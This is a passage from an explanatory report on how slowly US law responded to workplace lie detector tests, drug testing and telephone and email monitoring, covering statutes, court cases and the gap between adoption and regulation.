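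Congress had also paid attention to private testing since the mid-1960s. From the 93rd Congress, which began in 1973, to the 100th, members introduced almost 50 bills to ban, restrict or regulate it. In 1986 the House finally passed a bill, sponsored by Representative Pat Williams, that banned private testing but exempted five industries. In the Senate, the Republican Orrin Hatch and the Democrat Edward Kennedy sponsored a ban without industry exemptions. Their committee held a hearing on it in April 1986 and approved it, but the 99th Congress ended before the full Senate voted.

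On November 4, 1987, the House passed Williams's new bill by 254 votes to 158, this time with two industries exempt. Four weeks later, Hatch and Kennedy introduced a bill that dropped the idea of a total ban and restricted tests by type rather than by industry. It banned testing before hiring, which made up 70 percent of tests by the committee's figures, and random testing of existing staff, which made up another 15 percent. Employers could still test a worker whom they reasonably suspected in a specific loss, which covered the remaining 15 percent.

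That concession won over much of the opposition. Associations of railroads, bankers, restaurants, grocers, convenience stores and securities firms had opposed the House bill, but all endorsed the compromise. Their members kept the use of lie detectors that had the best evidence behind it, and they could still use the threat of a test to deter staff.

The Senate committee approved the bill by 13 votes to 3, with only Republicans opposed. Dan Quayle, one of the three, did not trust the polygraph, but he objected that federal law had until then regulated hiring decisions only to prevent discrimination. Strom Thurmond argued that the states were dealing with the matter, noting that 33 of them had passed laws on it since 1980.

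The Senate passed the bill on March 3, 1988, by 69 to 27. The CIA memo *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988) stated that the two chambers' votes were enough to override a veto, but the House vote of 254 to 158 was about 62 percent, short of the required two-thirds. The final version passed with more than two-thirds in both chambers, by 251 to 120 in the House and 68 to 24 in the Senate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants*. President Reagan, whose Justice Department had opposed the legislation, signed it on June 27 without a statement.

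### What the Act covers and what it leaves out

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* bars private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test, using the results of one, or punishing anyone for refusing. The ban on suggesting a test closes a gap that employers had used in states where they could ask for a test but not require one. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each, and workers can sue. The Act leaves stricter state laws, such as that of Massachusetts, in force.

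The Act exempts federal, state and local governments as employers, and it lets federal agencies test certain contractors in intelligence and defence work. Quayle thought this incoherent, and asked why a machine too unreliable to screen shop assistants should be trusted where screening mattered most. The committee replied that the Constitution already protected government workers and that national security agencies never relied on the test alone.

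Private employers have three exemptions:

- They may ask an employee to take a polygraph in an ongoing investigation of a loss such as theft, if the employee had access to the property and the employer states in writing why it suspects that person.
- Armored car, alarm and guard companies may test applicants who would protect sensitive sites or valuables.
- Companies authorized to handle controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to them, and existing staff in some investigations.

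A distributor like McKesson, which told reporters that it turned away a quarter of its applicants after their tests, could therefore go on screening some applicants. But an exempt employer cannot dismiss or reject someone based on a failed test alone. Each test must last at least 90 minutes, which made the 15-minute session illegal throughout the private sector, and the examiner may not ask about religion, politics, sex or unions.

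Congress defined "lie detector" to include future machines, but only mechanical or electrical ones. The definition does not cover drug tests, which the committee said were a different matter, or written honesty tests, which ask applicants about theft and their attitude toward it. The committee said it had heard few complaints about written tests. Quayle replied that senators would find plenty if they looked, and that written tests might be just as unfair as the polygraph.

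Cross (1989) found in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* that within about a year, employers were exploring written tests as a replacement for the polygraph, along with fuller reference checks and pre-recorded telephone interviews. By 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment had produced a study of the written tests, and the American Polygraph Association (1990) reprinted it in its journal. The Act may therefore have led employers to replace some polygraph screening with written tests, which raised the same question about innocent people who fail.

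Massachusetts defines lie detectors more broadly, including written examinations, and that breadth has brought the old law back into use. The employment lawyers Kokodis and Melnick report that claims under it were rare until 2023, when a job applicant sued an employer and set off a surge of similar suits. The applicant alleged that the employer's video assessment tool was an illegal lie detector, according to Fisher Phillips' *Massachusetts Employers Facing a Wave of Lie Detector Litigation*. Most of the later suits concern a much narrower issue, a notice missing from application forms.

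### The lag on each clock

The Act took effect on December 27, 1988, six months after Reagan signed it, so counting to either date gives the same number of whole years. The first row of the table counts from the lie detector's invention and is there only for comparison.

| Clock starts at | Years to first state ban (1959) | Years to federal Act (1988) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device assembled (about 1925) | 34 | 63 |
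| First commercial use (1931) | 28 | 57 |
| Wider business use (1950s) | 0 to 9 | 29 to 38 |
| Common use (about 1965 to 1983) | ban came first | 5 to 23 |

As with the wristband, the longest count of the lag includes decades when few workers encountered the device. Interpolating between the estimates for 1965, 1968, 1981 and 1987 suggests that employers gave more than half of all their tests in the last ten years before the Act. Workers tested in those years waited at most a decade for a federal rule. Testing had by then multiplied despite the state bans, so 1959 is a poor end date for the lag anywhere but Massachusetts.

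Workers in the 28 states that never restricted private lie detector testing had to wait until 1988 for protection. The Act only partly protects applicants to guard companies, which may still test them under certain conditions. After 38 years, it still does not protect people who fail written honesty tests.

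## How soon did the law respond to workplace drug testing?

American employers took up drug testing far faster than lie detectors. The share of large companies that tested passed a tenth between 1982 and 1985, about a decade after the first cheap test went on sale. Governments also responded quickly, some restricting testing and others requiring it. In 1985 San Francisco restricted testing by private employers, and the federal government began to require it on railroads. In November 1988, five months after President Reagan signed the law restricting lie detectors, the Department of Transportation ordered drug tests in industries with about four million covered workers. Congress has never put a general limit on drug testing by private employers.

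### A cheap screen and a costly check

Mass drug testing depends on pairing a cheap test with an expensive one. Rothstein's *Workplace Drug Testing* (1991) traces the techniques to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when clinics needed to monitor heroin use among their patients. In 1972 the Syva Corporation began selling a test called EMIT. By 1991 it cost about $5 a sample, and the equipment started at $3,500.

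EMIT is an immunoassay, a test that uses antibodies to detect a substance. A technician mixes urine with antibodies that bind to a particular drug, then adds a known amount of that drug attached to an enzyme. If the urine is clean, the antibodies bind to the added drug and the enzyme stops working. If the urine contains the drug or what the body turns it into, those molecules occupy the antibodies and the enzyme stays active. A machine then measures the enzyme's activity from the cloudiness of the solution.

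Some cold remedies and prescription medicines can cause false positives in antibody tests, so a sound testing programme checks every positive sample again using gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. This method separates the sample's components by how long each takes to pass through a glass column, then breaks up their molecules with electrons and identifies them from the fragments. In 1991 the machine cost $50,000 to $200,000 and each test $30 to $100, which made it too expensive to use on everyone.

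Without the second test, drug testing would have the same trouble as the polygraph. McCallion's *Drug-Testing in the Workplace* (1992) reports that 153 of 28,872 federal employees tested positive in the year to March 1990. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Omnibus Transportation Employee Testing Act of 1991* (1991) quotes an estimate that the first screen is 95 to 99 percent effective. If that means the screen wrongly flags 1 to 5 percent of clean samples, it would have accused about 290 to 1,440 innocent federal employees, compared with the 153 who tested positive. The second test can clear nearly all of them, whereas nothing could clear someone who failed a polygraph. But Rothstein reports that many employers who used quick on-site kits relied on a single result.

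Even a perfect test shows only that someone has taken a drug, not whether it affects their work. Marijuana residue can stay in urine for weeks. Cocaine can be gone in two or three days, while withdrawal still leaves a worker unfit for the job.

### From the armed forces to the Fortune 500

*A “Personal” History of Drug Testing* (Irving, 2020) dates the first military testing programme to June 1971. Widespread testing in the forces began in 1981. Irving describes testing spreading from there to federal employees, then to federally regulated industries and finally to other employers.

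The surveys suggest that more than a tenth of large companies were already testing for drugs by 1985, the year before the President ordered civilian agencies to start. Rothstein cites one estimate that the share of major corporations testing rose from 10 percent in 1982 to 25 percent in 1985, and another that the share of the Fortune 500 rose from 3 to 30 percent over the same years. *Prevalence of drug testing in the workplace* (Hartwell, Steele and colleagues, 1996) gives 18 percent of the Fortune 500 for 1985.

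The American Management Association's surveys of its member companies provide the longest series. The figures below come from McCallion, Greenburg (1990), in *Workplace Testing*; the Los Angeles Times (1993); and Drug Policy Facts' *Trends in Prevalence of Employee Drug Testing*.

| Year | Member companies that tested for drugs |
| --- | --- |
| 1987 | 21.5% |
| 1988 | 48% |
| 1989 | 51.5% |
| 1991 | 63% |
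| 1993 | 84.8% |
| 1996 | 81% |
| 2000 | 66% |
| 2004 | 62% |

The association's figures probably overstate the jump between 1987 and 1988. Hartwell and colleagues report that the same association found 28 percent of companies testing job applicants in 1987, which is impossible if only 21.5 percent tested anyone. Its members were also probably larger and more interested in personnel policy than most firms, so government-funded surveys are a better guide to the whole economy. In 1988, 16 percent of private worksites with 50 or more staff had a testing programme, compared with 2 percent of businesses with fewer than 50. By 1992–93, the figure for the larger worksites was 48 percent.

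Drug testing therefore became common among large employers between 1982 and 1985. The start of regular commercial use is harder to date, but it was probably after 1972, when EMIT went on sale, and no later than 1982, when the surveys already found companies testing.

Employers had little evidence that testing was worth the cost. One widely quoted study estimated that drug use cost business $60 billion a year. It found that people who had at some time used marijuana daily earned 28 percent less than others, and it attributed the whole gap to marijuana, ignoring differences such as education. The American Management Association (1996) found that 90 percent of survey respondents thought testing worked against drug abuse, but none could cite statistics to support this. Rothstein adds that drug use in the country fell sharply between 1985 and 1990, while testing by large companies more than tripled.

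### Limits from one city and a few states

San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 1 on November 18, 1985 to ban random drug testing of private employees. The Los Angeles Times' *S.F. Votes to Ban Random Drug Tests in Workplace* described the ordinance as probably the first in the country. Its sponsor, Bill Maher, had heard that a local company ordered 800 employees to give urine samples or lose their jobs, and fired a pregnant woman who refused. Employers could now test a worker only if they had reasonable grounds to think the worker was impaired on the job, and only if the impairment put someone in clear physical danger. They also had to pay for an independent analysis if the worker wanted one. They could still test job applicants. Quentin Kopp, who cast the dissenting vote, complained that employers could no longer test 90 percent of the city's workforce.

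A similar measure in Suffolk County, New York, failed when the county executive vetoed it, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. In 1987, Connecticut, Iowa, Minnesota, Montana, Rhode Island, Utah and Vermont passed workplace drug-testing laws. By September 1988, eight states had such laws, several based on a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union, according to *State Legislation* (Angarola and Rodriguez, 1989).

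The laws varied considerably in strength. The National Research Council's *The Legal Environment of Drug Testing* (1994) lists Iowa, Montana, Rhode Island and Vermont as banning random or blanket testing of employees. Connecticut, Maine, Minnesota and Oregon allowed random tests only in safety-sensitive jobs or restricted testing in other ways. Utah regulated how employers tested but not whom they could test. The laws usually protected job applicants less than employees.

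Connecticut's law names the testing technology too exactly. It requires an employer to have reasonable suspicion before giving an employee a "urinalysis drug test", and the law firm Pullman & Comley's *What Is a Regulated Drug Test?* points out that it therefore does not restrict newer methods. An employer can avoid the law by using a hair test, which reveals drug use from much further back than a urine test does, and so more about the employee's private life.

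Two older, technology-neutral laws also turned out to cover drug tests. California's courts apply the state constitution's right to privacy to private employers, and upheld a $485,000 award to a programmer fired by Southern Pacific Railroad for refusing to give a sample. In June 1989 the National Labor Relations Board ruled under federal labor law that unionized employers must bargain before testing current staff, though not before testing applicants. Unions usually won compromises that limited testing to cases of reasonable suspicion and offered treatment before punishment.

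### The federal government requires testing

The first federal mandate on private employers came in 1985, when the Federal Railroad Administration ordered railroads to test crews after serious accidents. *Executive Order 12564* (Reagan, 1986), dated September 15, required every federal agency to set up testing for staff in sensitive positions. Rothstein estimates that the order made 1.1 million of the 2.1 million civilian employees subject to testing.

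The Drug-Free Workplace Act of 1988 does not require drug testing. It covers organizations with federal grants or with federal contracts of $25,000 or more. They must publish a policy against drugs at work, give every employee a copy and run an awareness programme. Employees must report any conviction for a drug offence at work within five days, and the employer must then tell the contracting agency within ten days and either punish the employee or require treatment. An employer that does not comply can lose its funding. Contractors could use testing to show that they were complying, and the American Management Association names the act as one cause of testing's growth. The act therefore probably increased testing, but it should be counted as neither a limit on testing nor a mandate for it.

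Drug-testing mandates on transport companies followed a rail collision. On January 4, 1987, three Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak train travelling at more than 120 miles an hour. Sixteen people died and 174 were injured. The Conrail engineer and brakeman later testified that they had been smoking marijuana in the cab.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988) gave the engineer's impairment as one probable cause. The other was that regulators and Amtrak had not required, and Conrail had not used, automatic devices that could stop a train if its engineer missed a signal. The board also found that the whistle meant to alert the crew had been muffled and that the Amtrak train was going 20 miles an hour too fast. Drug testing could address only the engineer's impairment.

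The Transportation Department announced drug tests for its own staff 17 days after the collision, but it was carrying out an order Reagan had issued the previous September. The rule that came more directly out of Chase took 22 months. On November 21, 1988, the department ordered airlines, railroads, trucking companies, pipelines, shipping companies and transit systems to test workers in safety-sensitive jobs. Employers had to test applicants, crews after accidents and anyone they reasonably suspected of drug use. They also had to conduct random tests each year equal in number to half their covered workers. The 1985 rule already provided for tests after a crash like Chase, so random testing was the main addition for railroads.

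### What the Supreme Court decided in 1989

Meanwhile, railway unions had challenged the 1985 rule under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment does not restrict a private company acting on its own initiative. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, the Supreme Court held that a railroad testing under a federal rule acts for the government, and that taking and analysing blood, breath or urine is a search. It upheld the rule by 7 votes to 2. The majority reasoned that the tests required neither a warrant nor suspicion of a particular worker, because a crew member's brief lapse could kill people and because railroad workers expect less privacy in a heavily regulated industry.

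The Court decided *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* by 5 votes to 4 on the same day as the railroad case. The Customs Service required a drug test for promotion into jobs that involved intercepting drugs, carrying a gun or handling classified material. It had no evidence of a serious drug problem among its staff. The Court nevertheless upheld the tests for the first two groups and sent the question of classified material back to a lower court. Justice Antonin Scalia, who had voted to uphold the railroad tests, dissented. He argued that if carrying a gun justified testing, so would driving a car or working as a school crossing guard.

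Lower courts kept some limits on testing government employees. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the Justice Department randomly test its antitrust lawyers, because their work had no clear connection with drug use. Two years later the same court allowed the department to test an applicant for a job in the same division. It reasoned in part that private employers commonly tested applicants, which indicated what privacy society regarded as reasonable. A delay in regulating a practice can therefore weaken the case for limiting it later, at least where the legal standard depends on what people have come to expect.

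### Two months after Union Square

In 1990 an appeals court struck down the 1988 drug-testing requirement for bus and subway systems, because Congress had never authorized the transit agency, which mainly awarded grants, to set uniform national standards. The remaining rules covered drugs but not alcohol. Since 1987 the Senate had repeatedly passed a bill that would fill both gaps, but unions and civil libertarians had held it up in the House, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Test for Public Safety* explained.

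On August 28, 1991, a New York subway train derailed at Union Square, killing five people and injuring more than 200. Police said the motorman's alcohol level was more than twice New York's threshold for drunkenness. By October, House and Senate negotiators had put the testing provisions into a transport spending bill. The House had rejected alcohol testing in earlier years, but the wreck "changed things", according to the National Association of Railroad Passengers' *Hotline #689*, and the Bush administration now favoured it too. President Bush signed the bill on October 28.

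The act came two months after the Union Square subway crash but nearly five years after Chase, the accident that the Senate committee had put first in its case in May 1991. The two-month gap is weak evidence of how fast Congress can write a law, because the bill was already drafted when the subway crash happened.

The act required drug and alcohol testing in aviation, rail, trucking and mass transit, including for truck drivers who never left their own state. Laboratories had to confirm every positive screen by a second method and keep part of the sample so that the worker could have it tested independently. As a result, truck drivers tested under federal law had better protection against false results than office workers whose employers chose to test them in states without a testing law.

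The act also preempted inconsistent state and local laws, and courts held that federal regulations overrode parts of the Vermont and Rhode Island statutes. Within a few years, transport workers in those states lost protections they had gained in 1987.

### Cannabis since 2019

For three decades, state limits mostly concerned who could be tested and how. Legal cannabis raised a different problem, because a urine test can't tell whether a worker is high or smoked at home two weeks earlier. Colorado voters legalized recreational use in 2012, and the state already had a general law against firing people for lawful activities outside work. But in 2015 the Colorado Supreme Court held in *Coats v. Dish Network* that the law did not protect a quadriplegic telephone operator who used medical marijuana, because federal law still prohibited the drug.

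Workers therefore needed new statutes. In June 2019 Nevada barred most employers from rejecting applicants over a positive marijuana test, with exceptions for drivers, firefighters and other safety jobs. New York City banned most pre-employment marijuana tests the same year. Both laws took effect in 2020. New Jersey, New York State and Connecticut passed broader protections for off-duty use in 2021. According to *Notable Drug Testing Laws by State*, from the screening company ESS, Connecticut's law requires an employer to show impairment at work before acting against someone who tests positive for marijuana.

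California's statute, signed in 2022 and in force since January 1, 2024, bars most employers from penalizing a worker because a test found nonpsychoactive cannabis metabolites, the residues that remain after the effects have worn off. Employers may still use tests that do not screen for those residues. Washington State's law took effect the same day but protects only job applicants. In 2023, Minnesota removed cannabis from the definition of a drug in its 1987 testing statute, with exceptions for safety-sensitive and some other jobs.

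None of these laws overrides a federal testing mandate, so an interstate truck driver in Nevada gets no help from the state's statute.

### The lag for limits and for mandates

The table gives ranges because neither adoption date is exact. First commercial use falls between 1972 and 1982, and common use between 1982 and 1985.

| Binding rule | Years from first commercial use | Years from common use |
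| --- | --- | --- |
| **Limits on private employers** | | |
| San Francisco ordinance (1985) | 3 to 13 | 0 to 3 |
| First state statutes (1987) | 5 to 15 | 2 to 5 |
| General federal limit (none by 2026) | at least 44 | at least 41 |
| **Mandates on private employers** | | |
| Federal rule for railroads (1985) | 3 to 13 | 0 to 3 |
| Federal rules across transport (1988) | 6 to 16 | 3 to 6 |
| Act of Congress (1991) | 9 to 19 | 6 to 9 |

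If the first rule of any kind counts, state or national, limits on workplace drug testing came as quickly as mandates for it. Nationally, mandates arrived within six years of testing becoming common, but there is still no general limit after more than four decades. The state limits are also a poor substitute for a national one. In 1994, according to the National Research Council, a private employer outside the regulated industries and the few restrictive states could essentially test any employee at any time, with no guarantee that the result was accurate.

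The executive order should be counted separately because the government was both rule-maker and employer. It came five years after mass testing began in the armed forces.

The same starting dates work poorly for measuring the lag in cannabis protections. Nevada's 2019 law came 34 to 37 years after drug testing became common, but for most of that time Nevadans had no legal right to use cannabis. The legislature took less than three years after voters legalized recreational use in November 2016.

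## What happened to proposals to limit telephone and email monitoring?

Telephone companies were listening in on their operators by about 1906. Congress first limited the practice in 1968, in a law mainly about wiretapping. Employers may still listen to business calls, but they need consent to listen to personal ones. No similar limit protects email on a company's own system. Congress has never required private employers to tell workers about monitoring. Bills to require this failed in 1994 and 2000, and only three states have passed notice laws aimed at employers' electronic monitoring.

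### Sixty years of "service observing"

Greg Daugherty's History.com article on early switchboard operators describes spies who checked on them through a device called a listening board, in a passage about the years around 1899. In 1966, a Senate subcommittee questioned AT&T, whose Bell companies ran most American telephones. Time magazine reported that Hubert Kertz, a vice president, admitted the companies had listened in for more than 60 years. He called it "service observing", a kind of quality control, and the companies did it from 2,200 locked rooms. The subcommittee's chairman, Edward Long of Missouri, said they had monitored 36 million calls in 1965. That figure includes customers' calls, so it doesn't show how many workers the companies listened to. But Kertz's testimony gives a firmer date for regular commercial use, 1906 or earlier, in at least one industry.

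The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987) reported that many companies and public agencies that dealt with the public by telephone also listened in on employees' calls. Newer equipment let a supervisor join a call without a click or a drop in volume. Employers wanted to know that staff were polite and gave correct information, partly because the company could be liable for a mistake. No survey shows when the share of large employers listening in reached a tenth. The American Management Association found about 10 percent of its member companies recording and reviewing calls in 1997, and listening without recording was probably more widespread. The practice therefore became common no later than 1997, and perhaps by 1987.

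### What the wiretap law lets an employer hear

Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 forbids anyone to intercept the contents of a telephone call without a judge's approval. An offender could face a fine of up to $10,000 and five years in prison, and the victim could sue. Congress was thinking mostly of police and private wiretappers, but a supervisor on an extension telephone can break the law too. Two exceptions decide most cases about employers:

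- Under the consent exception, a private person may listen if one party to the call has agreed beforehand.
- Under the business-extension exception, ordinary telephone equipment does not count as an intercepting device while a business uses it in the ordinary course of its work.

Under a separate rule in the act, telephone companies may monitor calls when their service requires it, but they may use "service observing or random monitoring" only for mechanical and quality checks. Congress added that limit two years after Kertz testified.

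*Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Company* (1983), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, shows how the exceptions work. Carmie Watkins sold Yellow Pages advertising by telephone. Her employer told staff that it monitored sales calls for training, but that it allowed personal calls and would listen to them only long enough to recognize them as personal. In 1980, a friend called during Watkins's lunch hour and asked about her job interview at Lipton, another company. Watkins said it had gone well and she wanted the job. Her supervisor, Martha Little, was listening and told her own boss. Watkins found out, and after an angry meeting the company fired her. It soon apologized and took her back, but she left for Lipton within a week.

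The company argued that Watkins had consented by taking a job where she knew about the monitoring. The court disagreed, saying that she had consented only to the monitoring of sales calls and that knowing an employer can listen is not the same as agreeing to it. It contrasted her case with one from 1978, in which a court found that an employee had consented. He had kept making personal calls on a business-only line despite warnings, knowing that the company monitored the line and had provided other telephones for private use.

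The company also argued that a worker's plans to leave were its business, but the court held that the "ordinary course of business" does not cover everything that interests a company. Watkins was free to resign, so her interview was a private matter. An employer may intercept a personal call "to determine its nature but never its contents", so Little had to hang up as soon as she recognized the call as personal, even if she had already heard about Lipton. Because listening is itself the offence, Watkins could claim at least the statutory minimum in damages, then $1,000, even if she had lost nothing. The judges sent the case back to the trial court to establish how long Little had stayed on the line.

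Employers can easily get around the ruling by having staff agree to the monitoring of every call, including personal ones. The text of the 1968 act restricts the use of monitoring, but in practice the act works much like a notice rule, with heavy penalties for employers that skip the notice. About a dozen states go further and require everyone on the line to consent, which also protects customers.

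### Why email got less protection

Businesses could buy email services by about 1980, and some employers were reading staff email by 1990. That year Alana Shoars, who ran the email system at Epson America in California, sued the company, saying she had lost her job after objecting to a manager's reading of staff messages. Email monitoring became common between 1987 and 1997. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment still expected email to become more pervasive. The American Management Association found that about 15 percent of its members stored and reviewed staff email in 1997, and 38 percent in 2000.

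The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended the wiretap law to email in transit and raised the minimum damages for illegal interception to $10,000. It also made opening stored messages without permission a separate offence, but exempted whoever provides the email service, including an employer that runs its own system. The Office of Technology Assessment found the act ambiguous about whether employers could open their employees' computer files.

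The American Civil Liberties Union's *Legislative Briefing Kit* says more bluntly that the act stops employers from deliberately eavesdropping on purely personal conversations but does not protect personal messages sent by other means, such as email. A federal appeals court took much the same view in 2003, when an insurance agent sued Nationwide for searching his email. It ruled that the company had not intercepted anything, because the messages had already arrived, and that it was entitled to search its own server. If Watkins's friend had emailed her about Lipton on a company system, her employer could have read the entire exchange.

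### What Congress learned in 1987

House members, among them Don Edwards of California, requested the 1987 study. It covered listening in on calls, logging telephone numbers and call times, and using software to count keystrokes or time each task. Its summary estimates that employers judged around 6 million office workers at least partly on computer statistics, while its introduction says 4 to 6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported more than 7 million. All these figures concern computer statistics, so they don't show how many people had supervisors listening to their calls.

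Most of the 4 to 6 million did clerical or other repetitive work. The United States had about 20 million clerical employees in 1980, so the estimate equals 20 to 30 percent of that workforce. More than a third of working women had clerical jobs, compared with 6.3 percent of men.

Monitored workers reported more stress, but the researchers could not isolate the cause. A directory assistance operator, for instance, used a computer that timed each call and put the next one through as soon as the line was free. Her stress could have come from the timing, the pace or the lack of control.

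No federal law required monitoring to be fair, and a private employer did not have to tell staff that software was counting their keystrokes. Twenty-one states had laws on the privacy of employee records, but none had restricted monitoring itself. Massachusetts had considered banning monitoring devices used without an employee's express consent, but in 1969 the justices of its highest court advised that the bill would violate the US Constitution. The state had banned lie detector tests by employers ten years earlier. As with lie detectors, government workers got protection from monitoring before private ones. Federal agencies had to tell their own staff that a listening programme existed, though not when anyone was listening.

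The 1987 study offered Congress a choice of waiting, funding research on stress, or legislating to fill gaps in the law. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights* overstates the study's position in saying it recommended a "wait and see" approach. In favour of waiting, the study noted the thin evidence on health, the lack of court cases and the chance that unions and employers would settle the matter themselves. Employers that monitored harshly might also lose staff. But fewer than one office worker in five had a union, and some employers saved on pensions and raises when workers left.

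Some of the missing evidence has since appeared. The Labor Center's review of the research since 1987 finds that monitoring increases stress and causes other harms. Congress has still not acted on these findings.

### The Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act

*Is Electronic Monitoring Getting the Plug Pulled?* (Anderson, 1993) dates the first monitoring bills in Congress to 1987. Senator Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Senate's *Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act* on February 27, 1991, and Paul Wellstone of Minnesota joined him as a sponsor. According to Collins's *Bill Would Require Notices When Bosses Snoop on Employees*, Simon said that surveillance had turned many offices into "electronic sweatshops". At a Senate hearing, he stressed that the bill would restrict monitoring but not outlaw it.

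The bill did not pass, and supporters tried again in 1993. In April, Pat Williams, the Montana Democrat who had sponsored the House ban on lie detector tests, introduced the House version, H.R. 1900. Simon introduced a new Senate version in May. Employers would have had to tell new staff that their telephone calls, computers and email might be monitored, and the Secretary of Labor would have enforced the law. The House bill also covered congressional employees.

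Besides requiring notice, these bills would have barred employers from randomly monitoring anyone with at least five years' service and from monitoring workers in bathrooms or locker rooms. These restrictions gave employers more reason to resist the bills.

Unions and privacy groups supported the legislation, and the National Association of Manufacturers led the opposition. Companies argued that they needed monitoring for security. They could also cite their legal duties. American Express had told the 1987 researchers that it had to stop sending payment demands once a cardholder disputed a charge, and that only its monitoring system could show whether it had stopped.

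H.R. 1900 had 161 cosponsors, only nine of them Republicans, according to ProPublica's *H.R.1900*. Even if every cosponsor had a vote, Williams and the cosponsors were 56 votes short of a majority. The last major action ProPublica lists for the bill was on August 4, 1994. In a 1995 Wired article quoted by Elon University, John Whalen blamed gridlock, a "legislative coma" brought on by health-care reform, and lobbying by manufacturers.

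Whalen added that privacy advocates expected the bill to return. But Republicans had won both chambers in November 1994, and hardly any of them had backed it. Health care may explain why the bill stalled that summer, but the election better explains why no bill of similar scope followed for years. The lie detector bill had done better with a Republican sponsor in the Senate and a compromise that many business groups endorsed. A similar compromise was harder to reach on monitoring, which many companies used every day.

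### A bill that asked only for notice

The next serious attempt was much more modest. On July 20, 2000, Senator Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, and two House Republicans, Charles Canady of Florida and Bob Barr of Georgia, presented the Notice of Electronic Monitoring Act. ACLU (2000) urged Congress to pass it before adjourning.

PLANSPONSOR's *Can I Get a Little Privacy?* reported that the bill would not have required employers to change what they monitored or to give notice each time. Workers who discovered secret monitoring could have sued for up to $20,000. The bill would still have allowed secret monitoring in some circumstances, according to the ACLU's *Law Would Outlaw Bosses' Electronic Snooping* (2000). By then, nearly 80 percent of large American companies monitored staff communications, twice the share in 1997, according to American Management Association figures cited by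 PLANSPONSOR.

Canady chaired the House subcommittee that heard the bill on September 6, together with two bills on government surveillance. The full Judiciary Committee approved one of those, Canady's own H.R. 5018, by 20 votes to 1 on September 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2000 (H.R. 5018)*. The monitoring bill never reached a vote in the full House. It had sponsors from both parties and placed little burden on employers, but it was introduced less than four months before an election. Its failure is evidence against the idea that notice rules pass easily, at least in Congress.

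### Connecticut, Delaware and New York

Three states require employers to tell workers about monitoring, a rule Congress did not pass. The state laws differ in how employers must give notice and in the penalties for failing to do so.

| State | In force | What the employer must do | Civil penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connecticut | 1998 | Give written notice of the types of monitoring; a notice posted where staff can see it is enough | Up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second, $3,000 for each later one |
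| Delaware | 2001 | Show a notice every day the employee uses company email or internet, or give one notice that the employee acknowledges | $100 per violation |
| New York | May 2022 (signed November 2021) | Give written notice on hiring, get the employee's acknowledgement, and post a notice | Same as Connecticut |

Connecticut defines monitoring most broadly, including cameras and radio devices as well as telephones and computers, so its definition can cover equipment in vehicles. Connecticut employers may skip the notice if they reasonably suspect that staff are breaking the law, violating someone's legal rights or creating a hostile workplace, and monitoring may produce evidence. Delaware and New York exempt systems, such as spam filters, that manage the volume of email or protect a network without targeting a particular person.

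An employer can mostly comply with any of these laws by putting one sentence in a staff handbook and getting a signature. None of the laws limits what the employer may then read. The penalties are also small. A New York employer pays at most $500 for a first violation, while a worker could have won up to $20,000 under the failed federal bill. The three states with these laws have between 7 and 8 percent of the country's payroll jobs.

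### Bărbulescu and the European test

Some European countries limited monitoring much earlier. Since 1970, Italy has regulated equipment that can monitor workers remotely. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1987 that employers in Norway, Sweden and West Germany generally measured the output of groups, not individuals, mainly because of union agreements and laws on the quality of working life.

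The European Convention on Human Rights provides a broader, technology-neutral rule. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence, and the European Court of Human Rights applied it to a British policewoman's office telephone in 1997 and to a Welsh college employee's email in 2007. Both employers were public bodies. The court did not settle how the article applied to private companies' monitoring of messages until it heard the case of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer.

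Bărbulescu had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée and his brother. It fired him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. A smaller panel of the European court sided with Romania in January 2016.

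On September 5, 2017, the court's Grand Chamber reversed that decision by eleven votes to six, as SCL's *Employee Monitoring* (2017) reported. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) explains that the national courts had not fairly balanced his privacy against the company's interest in running smoothly. In particular, they had not determined whether the company warned him beforehand that it might monitor his messages. The Grand Chamber set out what national courts must ask in such cases:

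- Did the employer tell the worker clearly, and in advance, that it might monitor communications and how?
- How far did the monitoring go? Did the employer record only that messages passed or read their contents, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
- What legitimate reason did the employer have? Reading contents needs a weightier reason than logging traffic.
- Could the employer have achieved its aim by a less intrusive method?
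- What did the monitoring lead to for the worker, and did the employer use the results for its stated purpose?
- Did the worker have adequate safeguards, above all against the employer's reading messages without prior warning?

Workers must also be able to challenge the monitoring in court. New York requires employers only to give notice, but a European employer that gives notice can still lose if it read messages when a log of their times would have been enough. The Grand Chamber added that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to nothing, so workers keep some privacy protection even where the employer bans all personal messages.

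The ruling in Bărbulescu's case binds governments, not companies, so workers benefit only when their own country's courts apply it. Ten years after his employer read his messages, Bărbulescu received €1,365 for legal costs but no compensation for losing his job.

### How long workers have waited

The table uses the American adoption dates, so it leaves out Bărbulescu. Telephone monitoring was first used commercially in 1906 or earlier, and email monitoring between 1980 and 1990. Common use of both began between 1987 and 1997.

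| Binding rule | Years from first commercial use | Years from common use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Telephone** | | |
| Federal use restriction (1968) | at least 62 | rule probably came first |
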